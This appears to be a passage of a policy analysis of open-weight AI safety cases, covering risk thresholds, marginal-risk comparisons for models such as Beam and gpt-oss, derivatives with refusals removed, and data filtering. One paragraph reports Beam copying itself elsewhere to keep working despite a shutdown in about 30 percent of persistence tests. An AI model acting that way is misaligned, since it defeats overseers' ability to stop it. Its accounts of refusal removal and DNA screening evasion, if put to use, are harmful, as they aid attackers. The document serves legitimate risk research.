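| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

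Thresholds fall under the category of analyzing and evaluating risks. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion in that category would score only 28 percent, against 75 percent for governance. All 12 scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave Meta 90 percent for describing its risk tolerance in words and 0 percent for quantifying it. The companion *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave Meta 75 percent for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, and OpenAI 50 percent. On these scores, Meta has described what risk it will tolerate and how it will decide, but has not set a figure that an outsider could compare with a test result.

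SaferAI rates companies' written policies, not particular releases. Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out model reports, so they did not mark Meta down for its silence about the Llama 4 results. That helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in these ratings, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of conduct, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped write the policy of one company it graded, the Emirati firm G42, which came third with 24 percent.

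Many open-weight developers have no score. At the time of the study, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2) were among six companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

### The case for judgment over fixed cut-offs

Developers have good reasons not to base the decision on a single score. If OpenAI had bound itself to a score on the faulty version of ProtocolQA, for example, it would have had to act on an inflated result. Developers also replace tests as models outgrow them, and METR concedes that keeping thresholds constant is difficult when a company adds new benchmarks. Good judgment can also make a company more cautious than its own rule requires, for instance when a model scores just below the threshold on a test that leaves out something attackers would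 have.

Reed and colleagues accept much of this, and they consider a holistic approach justifiable while the science is young. They suggest that a developer publicly register, before testing, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than it expects. They don't ask for binding cut-offs, and the developer could still revise its interpretation as new information came in. METR makes a similar proposal for companies whose tests keep changing. These companies would regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

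The developers' argument is therefore a good reason to let them depart from a threshold, but not to let them keep it secret. If OpenAI has pre-registered thresholds, as it says, it cannot also argue that the science is too immature to set any. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that companies may be vague about their biology tests to avoid giving away dangerous information. That could justify withholding the questions, but a pass mark seems less likely to help an attacker. METR had also already signed a confidentiality agreement when OpenAI declined to share its thresholds.

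Publishing thresholds also lets outsiders object to bad ones. For example, AI Lab Watch calls two of Anthropic's published biology thresholds "absurd".

### Two proposed remedies

Readers can use STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, to check whether a developer has met the demand for an explanation. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. For full credit on the criterion about what a score can prove, the developer has to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, justify those ranges, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. Under another criterion, the developer has to state what evidence would have overturned the report's overall conclusion.

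McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has that skill, and would require more testing. Failing is more informative than passing because multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work.

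Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all three models were closed. If a developer is worried about revealing sensitive details, the standard allows an independent body to review the material and vouch for it in the report, as METR could have done for OpenAI. However, a developer can still earn full credit under the standard for explaining a badly chosen threshold.

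*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) addresses the choice of threshold for trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, count uplift as material only if the difference between people with and without the model passes two tests. It must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it must equal at least 10 percent of the scale's range, or ten percentage points on a probability scale. Both conditions must hold for people who use the model to write an attack plan from scratch and for people who use it to improve a plan they have already written.

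The researchers tried this on a model that had not yet been released, asking 527 non-experts to plan attacks on paper. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, but in all four fields the experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of cases. A developer that could choose its measure after seeing these results could have reported danger in all four fields or only in the radiological one.

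Gupta and colleagues report that the developer responded to the radiological result before wider deployment by training the model on examples aimed at the problem and updating its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer crossed the threshold. A developer of open weights could not rely on the same changes, because attackers could undo them.

The rule is a weak test of safety because a study too small to detect an effect will never cross the line. Ten percentage points can also be a large increase when success is rare. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 1 to 9 percent would multiply it by nine and still fall short on that measure. Expert panels estimated the chance that the biological plans made with the model's help would cause mass casualties, and the lowest panel average was 2.6 percent. By that estimate, the model could not have added ten points even if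 every plan would have had no chance of success without it. It could still have crossed the line on another measure, such as the accuracy of a single step, because crossing on one measure is enough. Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate the thresholds as models improve. They settled some of their other cut-offs in discussion with experts. Several of Gupta's team work for Amazon, which is itself subject to the thresholds it helps to set.

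## Whether "no worse than existing models" is a safe standard

A developer that cannot show its model is harmless can still argue that publishing it changes very little. The fifth premise of a low-risk claim is that the developer chose the right baseline for comparison. Developers increasingly compare their models with open-weight models that anyone can already download.

The argument for this standard is strong. Suppose attackers use the most capable model they can get. If a new model is no better at a dangerous task than the best one already available, its release doesn't make them any more capable of that task. Withholding it would prevent little harm, and researchers and businesses would lose the use of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The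 UK-led *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also treats marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions in proportion to the danger.

But b keeps rising. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues put the best open-weight models about 15 percent behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, scored Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claims 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about 20 percent less, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The 15 and 20 percent estimates may use different measures, so they don't show that the gap has widened. According to *Beyond the Binary*, open models catch up within "only a few months". If that continues, developers who release models a year from now will be comparing them with open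 models that are better than today's best closed ones.

### From low ability to comparison

Meta moved from claiming that Llama 3 gave attackers no meaningful help to claiming that Code World Model was no more dangerous than other open models. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch describes the newer method as testing a model, finding it less capable than other open models, and inferring that release is safe. He suggests Meta may not have argued this way before because its earlier models were closer to the state of the art. He also doubts the idea is entirely new, since he recalls something like it in Meta's safety framework.

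He called the Code World Model report Meta's best so far. He also thought its mediocre tests might be good enough, because Meta was only trying to show that its model was weaker than others. Meta reported these cyber results:

| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking (WMDP) | 63.6% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
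| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| Meta's own software-exploit challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Code World Model never had the sole highest score, so the comparison supports Meta. The table also contains some evidence of low ability that doesn't depend on the comparison, since none of the models broke into any machine, even when given the correct answer after each failed step. But Meta gave the models only basic tools and did not test them against a realistic corporate network with active defenders.

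For gpt-oss, OpenAI relied on both kinds of argument. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of their biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released version without web browsing. They still expected the release to add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". In the notation above, c was slightly greater than b, and OpenAI judged the difference acceptable and published the model.

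### What "Limited" means for Beam

Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in all four of its risk categories. To receive that rating, a model must not materially add to the threats that comparable open models already pose or materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

Even Reflection's highest rating for cyber offense, "Critical", is partly relative. It applies to a model that makes a decisive contribution to a severe attack, or to a broader advantage for attackers, that would have been impossible with an already released open model or a poorly protected closed one. The first such model to be published would therefore be rated Critical, but an equally dangerous model released later by another developer might not be.

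Reflection ran Beam and 12 other open models three times on each of these SecureBio tests:

| Biology test | Beam | Beam's rank | Top score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: practical work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test: routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
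| World-Class Biology: advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Fragment Design: splitting a DNA sequence into pieces that can be ordered and rejoined | 82.1% | 11th | 100% (three models) | None given |
| Screening Evasion: getting past checks on DNA orders | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | None given |

Beam came first on the pathogen test by only one correct answer out of 300. Over three runs of the 100-question test, it got 183 answers right (61 percent), and GLM-5.2 got 182 (60.7 percent). Three other models scored 60 percent. Beam is therefore level with the leading group, and its release hardly raised the best score available to attackers.

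All 13 models beat the human reference on that test, and the lowest scored 48.3 percent. This doesn't contradict Reflection's claim, which is only about how the models compare with one another. But that comparison doesn't show whether any of them is safe to publish.

Beating experts on these questions doesn't settle which of those is true. On the pathogen test, an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, which helps explain why the experts' scores are so low. The experts answered subsets of questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered everything. More importantly, nobody had to handle a pathogen. Hong's laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong between a good written answer and a finished experiment.

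The two agent tasks are closer to real work because the model uses software over many steps, but each contains only ten DNA sequences. Reflection did not order any DNA or try to assemble it. Beam's low rank also depends partly on how the company counted attempts. On Screening Evasion, taking the best of three attempts raises Beam's score from 27.9 to 51.6 percent and its rank from eleventh to fifth. On Fragment Design, Beam solved all ten tasks at least once, as did ten other models. Beam's average therefore understates how competitive it would be for someone who can recognize a good attempt.

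A model that is weaker on average is not necessarily weaker on the tasks that matter most. In chemistry, Beam scored 62.4 percent on multiple-choice questions, near the bottom of a range from 58.6 to 78.2 percent. On Irregular's 50 hacking challenges, the two strongest models solved 31 each. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, while most models solved nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones.

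Reflection assesses loss-of-control risk by asking whether people can still monitor, evaluate and control the model. In simulated tests, an auditor gave Beam opportunities to weaken controls on itself. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight, but it clearly violated its limits in about 30 percent of the tests of unauthorized persistence. All of those violations came from one of the three scenarios, in which Beam learned that a shutdown would interrupt its job and began copying itself elsewhere so the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was forbidden. Several other models scored zero without noticing that the shutdown would stop their work, so a lower score did not necessarily mean a model was more willing to obey.

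### Small increases can add up

Each developer in a series can truthfully claim to have added very little risk, even as the total risk becomes large. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of completing some dangerous project with the best open model available. Suppose also that each new leading model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value, and that every developer considers that increase immaterial.

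| New leading models released | Novice's chance of success | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | None | None |
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 10% | 573% |

If each of 20 releases made novices 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, they would end up nearly seven times as likely to succeed, though no developer would have reported an increase above 10 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the fable of a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that increases that are each acceptable on their own can add up to a substantial one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing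 models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", and it rejects letting a company justify an open release by comparing it with the company's own previous one.

Developers can answer that risk accumulates only when a new model is better than the best existing one. Twenty models that match it would leave the novice's chance at 1 percent. By Meta's results, Code World Model is no better than existing models. The objection that risk accumulates applies more directly to gpt-oss, which by OpenAI's own account was slightly better.

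But the tests are too coarse to reliably detect small increases in capability. Solving 11 Cybench challenges instead of 10 is a 10 percent improvement, but the extra solution could easily be luck. A developer could therefore, in good faith, describe a slightly more dangerous model as "comparable", and the next developer would then use that model as the baseline. Reflection is already training a larger model and wants each release to bring open models closer to the frontier. If it succeeds, it will eventually have no equally capable open model to compare with.

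A fixed limit would stop the accumulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they start measuring marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the increase should also be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example above, the first and twenty-first releases both raise a novice's chance of success by 10 percent, but the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the twenty-first adds almost 0.7.

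OpenAI's High threshold is a fixed limit, even if outsiders can't see the scores behind it. Meta also has a fixed scale, but it partly inferred Code World Model's "moderate" cyber rating from the model's similarity to other open models. That inference works only if the other models are moderate too. Reflection's definition of its "Limited" rating sets no fixed ceiling on biological or cyber capability, though the company also considers real-world barriers to misuse.

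### A baseline that nobody approved

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target", under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. A few weeks later, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without publishing comparable safety testing. The next developer could then compare its own release against those models too.

Developers have since compared new models with releases that were themselves assessed by comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta compared Code World Model with gpt-oss, an Alibaba model and its own Llama 4 Maverick, which it had released without publishing dangerous-capability results. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss and 11 newer models. None of these companies had to show that the models as a group were safe, and a careless release by any one company makes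 the comparison easier for the others to pass.

The developers' best reply is that an attacker can use Kimi K3 whether or not anyone tested it before release, and withholding Beam would not change that. This is correct about the effect of one release, but as a rule for the whole industry it lets the least careful company set the standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if risk thresholds also allowed for what competitors were expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

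These comparisons do provide useful evidence about other models. Reflection tested 12 rival models, whose developers may have published little about them. Meta's report on Code World Model included some scores for Llama 4 Maverick that were missing when Meta released Maverick.

Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for what every developer must show at a given level of capability, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. These conditions would have to be based on what a model can do, because a rule based on comparison with other models can loosen as those models improve, just as "no worse than existing models" can. For example, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. A sudden leap past the frontier would trigger those checks, but open models could keep improving just behind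 the closed ones without ever doing so.

### Cheaper, easier and different

In the simple argument with b and c, capability is a single number. But a new model can match older ones on a test and still help an attacker by costing less to run, working more reliably or being easier to modify. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, which is why Reflection can advertise it as needing a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company published the weights in October 2026 together with fine-tuning recipes, compressed versions and ready-made configurations for common software.

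How much cost matters depends on the attack. Someone planning a biological attack might need answers to a few hundred questions, so cheaper answers would hardly matter beside the cost of a laboratory. Someone searching software for flaws could run a model thousands of times, and a model at a third of the price would allow three times as many attempts for the same money, an advantage that scores per attempt do not measure.

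Beam also needs more hardware than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Even in Beam's most compressed version, at about four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 250 gigabytes. An attacker short of hardware would probably choose gpt-oss-120b. Beam's frequent refusals also make it less convenient to misuse without modification.

Two models with equal scores may also solve different problems. In Meta's Cybench test, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 challenges. Someone with both models could solve between 10 challenges, if the models solved the same ones, and 20, if they had none in common. Developers could easily address this by reporting how many problems the new model solved that none of the others did.

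Comparing dangerous capabilities leaves out the help a new model may give defenders. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), people can build new defenses or adapt existing ones after a release, and open models may help them do so. Reflection cites this benefit as a reason for rating Beam's cyber risk Limited, but its hacking challenges measure only attacks.

### Who chooses the comparison

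Developers choose which existing models to compare their releases with, and their choices differ. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists inconsistent baselines among the difficulties with marginal risk. OpenAI and Meta each used three open models, and OpenAI also used o3. Reflection used 12 models for its biology benchmarks, but only Kimi K3 in its small trial with novices and only GLM-5.3-Flash when measuring how easily people can monitor Beam's reasoning.

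Comparing a new model with more existing models can make the standard easier to meet, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will beat the new model on any given test. If the new model only has to score below the best existing model on each test, it could come second on all of them and still be the most dangerous overall, provided that each of the leaders is weak elsewhere. This matters for an attack that needs several skills at once. A better check is whether any single existing model is about as good as the new one at everything.

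Beam does fairly well on that stricter check. Kimi K3 beats it by at least 10 points on molecular biology, advanced biology, Screening Evasion and chemistry. Beam leads Kimi K3 by only 1 point on the pathogen test and about 1.5 points on virology. Judging by these tests, an attacker who already has Kimi K3 would gain little biological knowledge from Beam.

Meta's inclusion of its own model also looks harmless in this case. Without Llama 4 Maverick, at least one other model would still match or beat Code World Model on each cyber test. Beam's result depends more on which models are included. Reflection reports that Beam beat all the Western open models on the hacking challenges but not the leading open models. Compared only with Western models, Beam would have looked like a step forward for attackers. Reflection has a good reason to include the Chinese models, since anyone can download them.

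A developer deciding whether to publish weights can also use a baseline that does not depend on competitors. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* suggests comparing publication with offering the same model through a restricted service. The developer would then have to estimate how often attackers could get past the service's protections. For Beam, this comparison would isolate the effect of releasing the weights, which a ranking of open models cannot do.

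### When withholding weights matters

An analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to estimate the total harm that the step-by-step comparisons leave out. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons might cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. The baseline is a world where no model that capable has open weights and closed models have good safeguards.

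Most of that average comes from a small chance of a catastrophe. The analyst assumes that COVID killed about 30 million people and that these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points. The analyst calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to carry out such an attack.

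The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year covers the whole class of models. If ten developers had each released an equally capable model, removing any one of them would save almost nobody, because attackers would use the other nine. Each developer could therefore correctly say that its marginal risk was close to zero. Yet the estimate implies that about 100,000 lives a year would be saved if none of the ten had released. Withholding a model therefore matters most when it would be the first to cross a dangerous level, or when developers act together. Comparing a new model with existing ones can identify that first model only if the tests can detect that it has crossed that level.

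The analyst still thinks that releasing models at this level probably does more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The analyst puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, so even a small reduction in that chance could outweigh the deaths from biological attacks. Someone who considers a takeover much less likely but accepts the other figures would reach the opposite conclusion. The analyst agrees that accepting these deaths probably wouldn't make sense if society were going to handle future risks well.

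One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, and the case for releasing a model as large as Beam would be weaker. The analyst replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones, but accepted that the benefit was uncertain.

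The Redwood analysis also sets danger levels that don't depend on what other companies have released. The analyst thinks open release would probably become harmful on balance once a model could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy itself and survive without human help. The analyst is less certain about a model that could significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but expects the risk to rise sharply there too.

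Below those levels, the analyst favors removing virology data from training, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and screening DNA orders much more strictly, which could eliminate most of the risk. Unlike withholding a new model, screening also makes attacks harder for people using models they have already downloaded.

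## From one tested model to many derivatives

The sixth premise of a low-risk claim is that the finding stays true after release. A safety report covers one set of weights at one time, but other people keep publishing modified versions, most of which the developer never sees.

Risk can also fall after release, because defenders fix software flaws and attackers move on to newer models. Under a marginal-risk standard, an old model with better tools adds risk only if it outperforms newer models with the same tools.

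### How a published model can change

A hospital or software firm that fine-tunes a model for its own work may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users did this and warns that standard tests often miss the change. A developer can check for the problem before release by fine-tuning the model on harmless data and testing it again. It can also test deliberate retraining up to some budget, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. That test doesn't cover more expensive retraining, such as METR's example of a company that heavily retrains a model and republishes it.

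Removing refusals is the easiest change to test in advance, because a developer can cheaply do it to its own model, but few developers report having tried. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss described tests of a deliberately altered model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

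Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A small model trained on a large one's answers is usually weaker but cheaper to run, so tests of the large model give a rough upper limit on what the small one can do. That limit no longer applies if the small model learns from a different, stronger model. OpenAI gained little by training gpt-oss on another model's successful hacking attempts, but training on the output of a better model released a year later might help more.

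People also merge models by combining their weights, for example to add one model's reasoning ability to a model that doesn't refuse requests. Before release, a developer could try merging its model with those already published, but not with models released later.

Better software can make a model more dangerous without any change to the weights. Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests showed that this effect can be large. A developer can test with the best tools available and leave a margin for improvement, but to set that margin it has to predict how much the tools will improve.

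New information has a similar effect. Someone can train a model on papers published after its release, or let it search for them. A developer can measure how much existing documents help, but can't test the effect of research that nobody has done yet.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face (2026) reported that its site passed 2 million public models in 2025, and a later listing on the site shows 2,977,069. In August 2026, the company counted derivatives of the main model families in a report that Constellation Research quotes. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives download figures.

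| Developer | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151,448 | Over 3 billion in six months, according to Alibaba |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million in 2026 |
| Meta | About 58,000, including about 32,000 of Llama | 227 million in 2026 |

The Meta figures are calculated from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined and 4.7 times as many as Llama. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, perhaps because Alibaba includes derivatives on other sites. On Hugging Face alone, people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

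A single release can have thousands of derivatives. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 2,831 fine-tuned versions, according to the page for one of them, basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*. Some derivatives are several steps from any model the original developer tested. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7 percent of downloads go to models modified at least twice in succession.

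Download figures are only a rough guide to how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million downloads of Alibaba's main language models and 476 million of Meta's from November 2023 to March 2026. At Qwen's rate in February 2026, six months would bring about 920 million downloads, less than a third of what Alibaba claims. Either downloads have since surged or Alibaba is counting more models and more sites. Downloads also differ from users, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

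Most derivatives are unrelated to attacks. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 that had been deliberately altered to remove refusals. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Together they equal about 0.4 percent of the models Hugging Face lists.

The number of models stripped of their refusals is growing quickly. People published about 89 a month until late 2025, when somebody released a tool that automates the removal, and about 338 a month afterwards. About two-fifths of the entries 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models that small are generally much weaker than the ones that worry biosecurity experts, so the count is better evidence of how easily people remove refusals than of catastrophic risk.

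### When a result carries over to a derivative

Nobody can repeat a full safety assessment for every derivative, so developers need a way to decide when an old result still applies. OpenAI faced this problem in October 2025, when it released two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss called gpt-oss-safeguard. A website operator can give either model a written content policy, and the model labels posts according to it.

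OpenAI did not intend the models as chatbots, but it tested their safety in chat because anyone could use them that way. It did not repeat its worst-case study of biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company decided that the earlier study "cross applies" because it had trained the models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data.

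The conclusion is probably right, though the stated reason isn't enough to establish it. A better reason is that the original study already allowed for an attacker who retrains gpt-oss. Let V(model, B) be the most dangerous ability an attacker can reach by starting from a given model and spending a budget B. Suppose it would cost the attacker c to turn the original model into the derivative. Then

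V(derivative, B) ≤ V(original, B + c)

because someone with B + c could make the derivative first and still have B left to spend. If an attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget of $1 million could recreate gpt-oss-safeguard for $10,000, starting from it would be like having 1 percent more money, and the old result would almost certainly hold. If recreating a derivative would cost $10 million, the old study covers only a small part of the relevant budget. The cost also has to include data and expertise, and a derivative trained on private laboratory records might be impossible for an attacker to recreate at any price.

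The absence of new biology or hacking data doesn't guarantee a low c or rule out a gain in dangerous ability. The main weakness of OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss was poor general working habits. A company could correct those habits by training only on ordinary programming tasks, and that might make the model a better hacker. Casper and colleagues list the emergence of unsafe abilities from harmless data as an unsolved research question. Conversely, a small amount of new biology data might make no difference if the model already knew the material.

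The inequality also shows why other developers can't easily reuse OpenAI's argument. Reflection reported no retraining tests for Beam, so its results apply to a retraining budget close to zero. If someone fine-tunes Beam and its refusals weaken, Reflection's measured refusal rates will no longer apply. OpenAI had already removed the refusals in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, so losing them in a derivative wouldn't affect that part of its argument.

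A model's test results also become a weaker guide to its derivatives as attackers' tools change. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard less than three months after gpt-oss, when those tools had presumably not changed much. Applying the gpt-oss results to a derivative released two years later would be harder to justify.

### A test of models without refusals

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced the results of a pilot in July 2026 that compared ordinary models with published versions whose refusals had been removed. According to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the pilot covered 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse the organization has catalogued. All the prompts were in English, and each model had one chance to answer, with no follow-up.

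The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave help that the organization judged usable and beyond what a web search would easily find. The two models without refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

Two models are too few to show how such versions behave in general, but the result agrees with the sharp rise in compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues measured. However, compliance doesn't measure accuracy. The pilot's "uplift" also differs from what an uplift trial measures, because the organization graded written answers and had no human participants.

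The pilot does show that measurements of how often a model refuses are likely to become outdated, since they no longer hold once someone removes the refusals. Measurements of what the model can do may still hold, provided the developer made them without refusals in place. The open-weight Falcon3 ranked among the safest models in the pilot, alongside Anthropic's closed Claude, but only Falcon3's ranking can be undone by anyone who downloads the weights.

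Tech Against Terrorism doesn't want governments to ban open models. It would rather see action where people distribute and evaluate them.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* reports that the models scored close to random guessing on questions about such threats but kept their general abilities. The researchers then trained them on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of threat-related text, about 2,000 books' worth, and they still scored well below a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

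This is the most promising result for any of the proposed remedies, but it has a serious gap. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included with the question, and a search tool could also supply it. None of the defenses the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. A filtered model might still use such documents less well than a knowledgeable one, just as people without training are worse than experts at searching the literature. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

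Results from larger models have also been less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, apparently with little effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter. O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which a company selling a model to biologists might not accept. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic, and nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

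Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. The inventors of these defenses often report that the defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Defenses that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Researchers have mostly tested these defenses against fine-tuning, and have not tried to defeat them with merging or distillation.

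The number of training steps can also make a defense sound stronger than it is. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of steps. Finding the right training data could be harder than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical protections for open-weight models as "immature" overall, but notes evidence that filtering is more robust.

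### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. While the model is only on the developer's servers, the developer can still correct it. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the service also lets customers fine-tune the model, the developer can see what they try to turn it into before everyone can fine-tune it unobserved.

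Still, an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them. A developer could permanently hold back part of the model, so that users run most of it themselves and contact the developer's server for the rest, though such a model wouldn't strictly be open-weight. But attackers have easily reconstructed small missing portions in experiments, and researchers don't know how much of a large model would have to stay private. The constant communication with the server also slows the model down.

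Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten model families and found no mention of staged release in any of them. Özcan and colleagues would tie each increase in access to evidence of safety. Without such a condition, staging mainly delays the release, although the delay still gives defenders time to prepare.

### Watching and retesting derivatives

Hosting sites miss many dangerous derivatives. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Under its content policy, Hugging Face had labeled 16.5 percent of these models as not for all audiences. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, though the most popular one accounted for about a ninth of the total.

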